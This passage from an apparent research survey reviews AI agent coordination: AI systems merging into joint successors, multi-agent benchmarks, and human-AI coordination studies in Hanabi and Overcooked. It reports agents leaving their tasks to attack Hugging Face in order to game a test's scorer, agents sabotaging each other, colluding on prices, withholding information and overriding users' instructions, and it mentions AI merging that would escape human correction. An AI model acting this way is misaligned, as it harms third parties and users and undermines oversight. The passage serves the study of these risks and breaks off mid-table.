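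Leskelä considers whether advanced systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, since systems that others can trust would gain more from trade. Early systems would then be poor at making credible promises, and their successors much better. She doubts this would close every loophole, because an agent could arrange something in its surroundings before becoming transparent, and even a careful inspection of its code afterwards would not reveal it.

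She also considers ways to manage without transparency. The parties could jointly pay for a much more powerful system to check their intentions, although its running costs might exceed what they gain from the agreements, and it might not understand them either. Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their long history, A and C can make agreements through B. Both methods closely resemble how people already use notaries and mutual acquaintances.

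A more practical approach is to make only the agreement readable. Two coding agents with private instructions could add a ten-line rule to the shared repository that makes the merge tool accept a change only if it passes the tests for both features. Neither agent has to understand the other's network, because the merge tool applies the rule without input from either of them. This works only for promises that a program can carry out and check. It also gives machines no advantage over mixed teams, since the engineer can read the rule, object to it and bind herself by it too.

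### Building a joint successor

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a way for AI systems to cooperate without needing to read an existing system's code. He began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with what each hides from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, because the people who run a large company don't fully share its owners' aims. Two AI systems might avoid this second set of problems by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then transferring all their information and property to it.

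Dai's main point is that the two AIs would have to verify only that the new system pursues the agreed goals, and they could do so while building it. He thought this would be much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, a whole society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into one. Systems that cannot merge but can modify themselves could instead all adopt the same combined goals, with a trusted third party checking that they had. Dai noted that this second process might stop when only two blocs are left, because there would be no third party.

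In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considered what this would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if both kept to the same laws, as retired people do in a country where they no longer work. Dai replied that machines that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on sharing that protection. He also worried that AI systems designed to let people correct them or shut them down might be unable to merge with systems that lack this feature, and could lose out to competitors that merge freely.

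The argument is easiest to state for AI systems with a utility function, a formula that assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. No one can read such a formula off a language model. Dai replies that a system might isolate whatever part of its network acts as a utility function, or that two systems could negotiate compromise values for a successor even without utility functions. He also argues that systems whose goals are easy to isolate would gain so much from merging that they would displace more opaque systems. That would happen only if they were nearly as capable as the opaque systems, and there is no evidence yet on whether they would be.

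Even with utility functions, averaging can produce an odd compromise. Suppose the successor has ten units of resources, and each unit can produce either 3 points by A's standard or 1 point by B's. Let w be the weight on A's points and 1 − w the weight on B's. If w is above ¼, each unit adds more to the weighted total when spent on A's project, so B gets nothing; if w is below ¼, A gets nothing. At exactly ¼, the successor is indifferent, and the formula does not determine how to divide the units. The two AIs could draw lots or fix a division in advance, and the problem is smaller if each extra unit brings less benefit than the one before. They still have to bargain over the terms, and each has a reason to misstate what it wants.

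Dai's claim about verification also assumes that the builders can tell what they are building. Developers make today's models by training them, and watching the training from start to finish does not show what goals the finished model will pursue. Two AIs supervising a training run would face the same problem, unless they knew a way to design minds that human researchers have not found. This seems a more serious obstacle than the missing formula, because compromise values are of little use if the parties cannot check that the successor has them.

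Dai has also described a way for AIs to coordinate without merging. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he argues that one highly capable AI, or many copies of it that all serve the same person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. Copies with a single aim would avoid the conflicts of interest that make large organisations expensive to manage. They would still need a way to divide the work, since the 18 agents trying to build the same game shared an aim and still chose the same branch name.

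## How well do AI agents work together today?

Until recently, developers trained AI agents mainly to work alone or to assist one person. Most of the experiments below give the same task first to one agent and then to two, to measure how much ability an agent loses when it has to share the task. Only one of them also includes results from groups of people.

### Half a maze each

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes with walls in 30% of the cells and a shortest route of about seven to nine steps. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other in any form for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. Another model, GPT-4.1, then read the conversation and extracted their route.

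The score is the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered. If the shortest route is *a* steps long and the pair's last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short of a goal eight steps away scores 0.75, and a pair that ends further from the goal than it started scores below zero.

Each model also solved mazes alone, with either the full map or both half-maps. The half-maps give the fairer comparison, because the single agent has to combine the same split information as the pair. About a third of the models did noticeably worse with two half-maps than with a full one. Nearly all the models did worse again when a copy of the same model held the second half, including models that solved almost every maze alone. The drop was especially large for small models that developers had trained to imitate a larger one.

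A conversation between two copies of xAI's Grok 3 illustrates one cause. The first agent wrote positions as (row, column) and the second as (column, row), but neither said so. The mismatch was not obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both formats. The first agent suggested moving right to (1,2), which was open on its map. The second agent used (1,2) for the cell directly below the start, in row 2 and column 1, which was a wall on its map. It replied that (1,2) was a wall and proposed moving down instead. The first agent had already told it, wrongly, that the cell below was open. The first agent then apologised, accepted that (1,2) was a wall even though its own map showed it as open, and agreed to move down, where the wall actually was.

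These two agents had the same training, which had taught each of them both ways of writing coordinates but not which one a partner would use. A single sentence could have established the convention they needed.

Stronger models were more likely to write that sentence. OpenAI's o3 typically opened by stating where the numbering began, listing every cell on its map and asking for the missing ones. Two copies of o3 averaged 0.88, while two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39. When the two models were paired with each other, they scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, and o3 adopted the same step-by-step style and never described its whole map.

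Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write the opening message, then replaced o3 with a copy of GPT-4.1 mini. o3 had seen only half the maze, so it could not have supplied the route, but its message still raised the weaker pair's score substantially. The longer the two weaker agents had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3.

Agents from different companies sometimes worked together as well as two copies of the same model. xAI's Grok 3 mini scored 0.90 with its own copy and between 0.82 and 0.90 when it opened a conversation with a model from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. It tended to challenge a partner's mistaken claims. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less adaptable. It scored 0.36 with its own copy, 0.71 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation and 0.35 when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did, though both of those partners were stronger than Flash-Lite. The newest models in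 the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025.

### Two features in one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents delivered both features in about 25% of the 652 coding tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that wrote both features itself. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks, the agents presumably have effort to spare for coordination, and on the hardest ones the single agent usually fails too.

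Khatua and colleagues repeated the test with messaging switched off. The success rate showed no statistically significant change, even though the agents had been spending up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts, in which two changes to the same lines cannot be combined automatically, for four of the five models. The agents used messages mostly to agree on where each would edit, and much less to agree on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines cleanly but never discussed which parameter values to use, and the merged program failed its tests.

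As in the mazes, the first message mattered. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 51.5% of the other runs. Agents that plan early may be more capable in general, but the difference appeared at nearly every level of difficulty.

Khatua and colleagues then read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange necessary information, for example because one left a direct question unanswered. The largest group of failures therefore came from agents modelling their partners poorly. Human unpredictability does not explain this problem, since the partner was a copy of the agent and had stated its plans in writing.

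The test made some of these failures more likely. Each agent worked in its own copy of the program and could not see its partner's, so it could not check its partner's claims that code was finished. Engineers can normally open a colleague's branch. Khatua and colleagues say that adding people to a team usually makes it more productive, but they did not give these tasks to pairs of engineers. *CooperBench* therefore measures S(AI,AI) and the score of one agent working alone, but not S(human,human).

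Success fell further in larger groups, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four on a selection of 46 tasks. Part of this decline is to be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature succeeds independently 83% of the time, two both succeed in 69% of cases, all three in 57% and all four in 47%. The observed rates for three and four agents are lower than this, so coordination probably became harder as well, although 46 tasks are too few to say by how much.

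### When helping costs nothing

An agent can also fail its partners by not trying to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game to distinguish this from a lack of skill. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each copy always has two tasks to complete, and each task needs four pieces. A public list shows who holds what. Agents can request pieces without penalty, and they keep a copy of any piece they send. All ten have instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

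The best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for and hand in every finished task. A program that does this completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79% as many, compared with 65% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50% for o3-mini and 17% for o3.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, groups of o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so they knew what to ask for and when to hand in their work. When the system made the requests and the agents had to answer them, they reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information although it gained nothing from this, and they found explicit reasoning about withholding information in the private notes of poorly performing models. A small payment for sharing considerably improved these models' results.

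The method doesn't perfectly separate unwillingness to share from inability. In the ordinary game, agents running on o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and completed half the maximum. When the system made the requests, they completed only 17%. Because the agents shared so readily in the ordinary game, this drop isn't clear evidence that they were unwilling. They may have been unable to handle the large number of automatic requests.

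The result for o3 is striking because two copies of it did so well in the mazes, where either both partners reached the goal or neither did. In this game, each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it handed in, so answering a request benefited another agent. The agents had instructions to ignore the distinction between their own revenue and others', but o3 apparently did not ignore it.

### People and models at the same game

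*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) is the most direct comparison between groups of people and groups of models. In the game it uses, each player submits a number without seeing the others' numbers or talking to anyone, and the group has 15 rounds to make the total equal a hidden target. After each round, every player receives the same feedback, which is the exact error (such as "too low by 25") in half the games and only its direction in the other half. Groups of 2 to 17 copies of one model played for the same targets as human groups of the same sizes from a 2011 experiment.

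The table gives the average number of rounds needed to solve a game, counting an unsolved game as 15, so lower numbers are better. The models were told to reason before answering.

| Group | 2–3 players, exact error | 2–3 players, direction | 4–7 players, exact error | 4–7 players, direction | 10–17 players, exact error | 10–17 players, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.34 | 9.29 | 8.72 | 10.84 | 11.05 | 12.85 |
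| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.02 | 6.65 | 8.40 | 10.48 | 12.00 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.37 | 6.72 | 8.08 | 7.60 | 12.85 | 13.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.98 | 8.09 | 13.68 | 11.60 | 15.00 | 14.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.34 | 7.21 | 14.64 | 10.00 | 14.75 | 14.10 |

In this one game, groups of AI agents sometimes coordinate better than groups of people and sometimes worse. In the smallest groups, every model did better than people when the feedback gave only the direction of the error, but worse when it gave the exact error. The two DeepSeek models were slightly faster than people in medium-sized groups. The results for large groups come from only four sessions, so small differences there mean little.

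Exact feedback helps only if the players divide the correction among themselves. If three players' total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the new total is 60 too high. They could each add 10 instead, or one could add 30 while the others keep their numbers the same. Copies of the same model tend to react alike to the same feedback, and they sometimes submitted identical numbers.

On average, groups of models changed their total by 139% of the error, and human groups changed theirs by 77%. A correction of that size leaves the models past the target by 39% of the original error and people short of it by 23%. A group that corrected by more than 200% would move further from the target every round.

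In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model agent did this. Human groups became faster with practice, by 0.6 to 0.9 rounds per game depending on the feedback, while most groups of models hardly improved.

Mixing different models in one group didn't produce this division of roles. With exact feedback, mixed groups of four or more never found the target within 15 rounds. Maini and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, by rewarding it for keeping its number. Groups that had learned to keep their numbers some of the time often solved more games than groups that always or never changed them. The study used only models from 2024 or 2025 and didn't test groups that combined people with models.

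### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic tested newer models in August 2026 by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that enter the game only when someone merges them.

In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. For both models, the merged share fell steeply as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 merged a high share while its agents also worked on one another's files.

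Anthropic describes the agents that kept to their own files as hardly working together. That seems a little harsh, since engineers also divide a program so that they rarely edit the same lines. Dividing the files is a sound way to spread the work among agents, but it fails when one change affects files that belong to several of them.

The finished games were all too bad to show which approach was better. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces made no sense. Assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Lin reports a similar result from Cursor, which makes programming tools, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor's agents built a web browser from scratch that worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

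Groups do better when the work divides easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, about a third as many per token. But the independent agents had to search assigned parts of the code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside those parts. In the core code that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Freedom to choose where to search may explain the group's advantage just as well as communication does.

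Simple matching problems are even easier for agents. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

Pooling scattered facts is harder. In Anthropic's test with groups of four, described earlier, only Mythos 5 usually managed it, and groups of the other models mostly chose the wrong option. Psychologists have found that human groups make the same mistake. They discuss what everyone already knows, and members with unusual information keep it to themselves or give way to the apparent consensus. Anthropic didn't test people, so its results don't show whether groups of Mythos 5 do better than human groups.

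An agent that trusted every partner would pool information better in the first test but do worse in a second one, in which an agent made decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Conflicting instructions caused the worst behaviour. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage each other's work. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

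Some truces ended the conflict between agents but served their users less well. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the program ran fastest, and the agents with slower versions withdrew. This left two of the three instructions unfulfilled, although nobody had asked the users who gave them whether speed was their priority. In many other runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide.

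### Agents trained to work in groups

OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents. It sometimes gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He credits the improvement since then mainly to more capable models and has not explained what else OpenAI changed.

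In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised themselves on an unplanned scale during ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, another research organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some had mistakenly received impossible tasks. One agent set up a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They hoped to get credit for tasks they could not solve.

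The agents organised themselves without instructions from anyone. The founder of the board passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a larger budget, which became the main coordinator. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Recipients often passed on parts of their work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. Agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to keep each other from interfering with shared tools. These new conventions spread among agents that had never had a common plan.

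Some agents took losses for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. The results went to the board, where others could use them. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time.

Despite its size, the group apparently misunderstood how the test was scored. Within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they spent days looking for ways around this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the scorer would have accepted the answers. The agents apparently did not correct the mistake despite exchanging tens of thousands of messages.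 The coordinator complained about duplicated work, and some attempts to share tools ended in conflict. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

They were also quick to follow each other. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but also expressed a wish to help their "peers". They were mostly copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

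Understanding AI links this behaviour to OpenAI's new training. The link is plausible but unproven, because METR did not examine how the behaviour arose and nobody has tested how a model trained only to work alone behaves in the same situation. METR's numbers are approximate, since its investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

Misbehaviour can also divide a group. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. Some discovered how to cheat and cheating suddenly spread, but other agents then tried to stop it.

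### What do extra agents add?

Economists describe the returns to larger teams with the formula

output ∝ N^λ

where N is the number of workers and λ measures how well they can work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. Below 1, they get in each other's way or duplicate work, so each addition brings less. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford quoted by Understanding AI, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows what this means, with the output of one agent counted as 1.

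| λ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 |

At λ = 0.6, finishing a job in half the time takes 3.2 times as many agents, so total work rises by about 60%. That may still be worthwhile when time is short, since nobody has to hire or train the extra agents.

Ord notes that his range agrees with economists' estimates for human teams. If he is right, agents gain no special advantage from growing in number, whatever they gain from speed. But λ describes only how returns shrink as a team grows, so two teams can have the same λ while one produces ten times as much as the other at every size. The formula also assumes that more workers always help at least a little, which was not true of the coding agents in *CooperBench*.

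Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results, shows the same pattern of diminishing returns. According to Understanding AI, results improved most between one agent and ten, and much less beyond that. Given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown said he had no evidence that so many were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but the company had not paid for a second run to find out. He gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and the rest to the strength of the model.

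Naam, a futurist, doubts that large groups of agents will rapidly make AI more intelligent. He argues that they mostly help finish a job sooner, rather than solve a harder one. In his reading of the available experiments, the ability to solve harder problems grows at best logarithmically with the number of agents, so each tenfold increase adds the same gain. Going from 10 agents to 100 would help as much as going from 100 to 1,000, at a tenth of the additional cost. He acknowledges that there are few experiments with large groups and that better ways of dividing the work could change this conclusion.

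A September 2026 study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, gives some reason to expect more of agent teams. According to Understanding AI, teams outscored single agents on certain tests even when the single agents had ample time and resources, and on one task only a team succeeded. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. The pairs in *CooperBench* could not do this because neither agent could run its partner's code before the merge.

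## Why do agents that work well with their own copies fail with people?

Researchers first measured this failure in games. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that raised the score. They had no knowledge of anything outside their game and could not talk. Many scored almost perfectly with their own copies but very badly with people or other agents.

### Ten levers and a stranger

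In the lever game described earlier, copies that train together can settle on any of the nine levers worth 1, but two strangers do best if they both pull the only lever worth 0.9.

The odd lever is a good choice even for a player who doubts that the stranger will think of it. Let q be the probability that the stranger pulls it, and suppose the stranger otherwise picks at random among the other nine. Pulling the odd lever then earns 0.9q on average, while pulling any other earns (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is better when q is above about 11%.

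These agents can fail even with a partner who behaves predictably. Suppose an agent has learned to pull the third lever and meets someone who always pulls the seventh. Anybody could predict her choice after one round, but the agent keeps scoring nothing unless it can change its own choice in response. An agent that can't do this would do better with an erratic partner, who would sometimes pull the third lever.

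Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which changes the partner that an agent meets in training. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest value of

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling of everything that the rules treat as interchangeable, and E is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that favours the third lever now finds its partner on any of the nine and earns 0.11. Shuffling never moves the odd lever, so an agent that favours it earns 0.9, and ordinary trial and error leads there.

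### From 24 points to under 3

The card game Hanabi gives agents far more room to invent conventions. Players try to lay out cards of five colours, each colour in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points, and a third mistake ends the game. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Players can give hints a second meaning, such as agreeing that a certain colour means "discard your first card". The five colours are interchangeable, like the nine levers, so the rules give players no reason to choose one colour over another for this signal.

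Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable or safe to discard. The table shows average scores.

| Training method | With the agent's own copy | With another agent trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
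| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". No people took part in these games, so human behaviour can't explain the fall from 23.97 to 2.52. Differences in network design may explain some of it, since each method's 12 agents used four designs. Other-Play removed only the codes that depended on a particular colour, and one agent trained with it still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

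Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost 45% of those games by making three mistakes. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost 85% of games that way.

This self-play agent averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, more than twice its score with people. Separate training can therefore produce compatible habits that people do not share. But the experiment included no human pairs, and club players would presumably have lost some points with any partner.

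People's hints also follow conventions, some of which a simple program can use. Fukushima and colleagues analysed older games between people and a rule-based agent that treated hints as signals to play a card. The agent's plays failed 16.9 percentage points less often than would be expected from the literal content of the hints.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The researchers collected 12 to 17 usable games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings into two halves and trained a separate program on each half to imitate the players. One program served as a training partner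 for new agents, and the other stood in for a person during tests.

Self-play agents scored very well with their copies and much worse with the stand-in. Agents that had trained with the first imitation did considerably better with the stand-in, and agents that had trained with the stand-in did best, since their training gave them, in effect, an accurate model of their partner. This comparison comes close to the experiment proposed at the start, which separates a partner's skill from how well the agent predicts the partner. Even the best agents scored less with the stand-in than two self-play agents did together, because the stand-in was a weaker cook. But they scored far more with it than self-play agents did, and that difference came from the self-play agents having trained with the wrong partner.

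In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that made a nearly optimal joint plan and revised it after every step. Although the stand-in in this test always made the same choice in the same situation, the planner's score still dropped sharply, largely because it planned for a partner that moved optimally and the stand-in was much slower. The score rose again when the planner had an exact model of its partner. With an inexact model, the planner often got stuck in a loop with its partner and delivered little or nothing.

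Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained on the imitation of people did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens, they and their human partners outscored pairs of people.

Their advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people learn an agent's habits and work around them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents waited beside one pot while the person filled the other.

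Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games because players did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play agents was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Deliberate obstruction does make people harder to predict, but the self-play agents' habits caused problems even with people who were trying to help.

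These habits may not be the main cause of failure in Overcooked. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures largely to poor state coverage, meaning that the agents had practised in too few of the situations that a new partner creates. An agent whose partner has always moved quickly may not know what to do when a new partner stands still in a narrow passage. It needs more varied practice, whether or not the new partner follows any convention. Gessler and colleagues therefore consider the original game a poor test of coordination with strangers. In their new version, which adds chance and gives the players different information, varied practice alone is not enough.

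Conventions do arise in Overcooked, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, placed separately trained agents in the same corner of the ring-shaped kitchen, each holding an onion. Some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Overcooked thus combines the problems of conventions and lack of practice, while the lever game isolates the problem of conventions.

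### Practising with many partners

One remedy for both problems is to train with a varied set of partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved each one at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 versions. Agents from different training runs have different conventions, and the earlier versions are less skilled. The 96 versions had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adjust to them. If they had all kept learning together, they would probably have developed one shared way of playing.

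The table shows average soup deliveries per game, with and without the less skilled versions in training.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three stages | Trained with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both versions of the method covered 32 sets of conventions, but adding weak and average partners more than doubled deliveries with the model that imitates people. Much of the earlier difficulty therefore apparently came from partners being slow or clumsy. This result fits Gessler and colleagues' explanation and suggests that an agent's poor results with people can come from trouble working with beginners rather than with people in general.

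In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with any of three rival agents. People also preferred the new agent as a partner. One rival had trained with an imitation of human play, as in the work of Carroll and colleagues, but that imitation was based on only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so the result is weak evidence against learning from people.

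Greater variety among training partners can help further. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Only the agent trained with partners chosen for their different conventions did better. The margin was barely significant, but this is another case in which a person and an agent did at least as well as two people.

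A varied set of training partners still leaves out some human behaviour. In Strouse and colleagues' method, all the partners were learning to score points, so none had preferences of its own. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained with those partners added onions to the pot anyway, which made the soup worthless. No partner in training had behaved this way, although the person's behaviour was easy to predict.

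The lever game shows a deeper limit of training with a group of self-play agents. These agents all pull levers that pay 1, so even a large group contains no partner that pulls the odd one. An agent that trains with the group learns nothing about the best choice for a single meeting with a stranger. Hu and colleagues tried training with a population of agents in Hanabi, and it did not help there either.

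Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They also trained the agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's move. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, this agent achieved the highest average score of the six tested, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in the test kitchens, whereas four of the other five agents had.

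Training in varied kitchens was not enough by itself. In a simpler game, two agents earned points only when they both stood on the same one of two goals. When tested with unfamiliar partners and goal positions, agents that had practised in many settings but only with copies of themselves scored about half as much as agents that had also practised with varied partners.

### What do human games add?

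The most direct way to learn people's conventions is to study their games. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works in Hanabi. The researchers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online platform and used them to train stand-ins for human players. The stand-ins first learned to imitate the recorded moves, then improved by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. The two-player stand-ins correctly predicted a person's next move 63% of the time.

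Competitors receive 3,079 of the human games and play 1,000 games with the stand-ins. Three mistakes reduce the score to zero, whereas Hu and colleagues let their players keep the points they had earned. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable. The table gives average scores with the stand-ins.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human games | 21.04 | not tested |
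| Trained with an imitation of people (small set of games) | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Trained with varied partners, as by Strouse and colleagues | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Plain imitation of people (small set of games) | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Trained with an imitation of people (all games) | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Stand-ins with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Plain imitation did worst because a program that only copies moves plays poorly in positions that its examples don't cover. Training an agent to work with the imitation was far more effective. With all the games to learn from, such an agent came within 0.2 points of the stand-ins' own score in the two-player game, so a good partner model removed nearly all the disadvantage of being a newcomer in this setting.

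That is strong evidence against blaming human unpredictability, but it comes from programs that imitate people, and Dizdarević and colleagues have yet to check their results with real players. The programs also learned from the same games as the imitation used in the agent's training. Real players may be less regular than these programs, and those on this platform follow a published set of conventions that makes their play easier to learn than most people's.

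Off-Belief Learning, the best agent in the low-data setting, used no human games. Evidently, an agent can do well with people's conventions without copying them, as long as its own play does not depend on private conventions. Training with varied partners worked less well here than in Overcooked, perhaps because Hanabi allows far more conventions than a few dozen partners can cover.

### Adjusting to one partner

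An agent could also start without the right convention and learn it from its current partner. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained a transformer to do this in Overcooked. The training data came from 36 pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent had a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes, and the other had learned the best response to it. The transformer learned to predict the second agent's move from a record of earlier games. In use, it adjusts its play based on its last five games with the current partner, without further training.

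When the researchers replaced one artificial partner with another that had different preferences, the transformer needed 3.67 games on average to recover. It did worse with a longer record of past games, apparently because the older games no longer reflected what the partner was doing.

Thirty-six people each played eight rounds in a row with four different agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Half of them chose the transformer as the best partner. The table shows each agent's average score with people alongside its average score with artificial partners in the same kitchen. The two sets of scores may not be directly comparable, but they should rank the agents in a similar order if artificial partners are a good substitute for people.

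| Agent | With artificial partners | With people |
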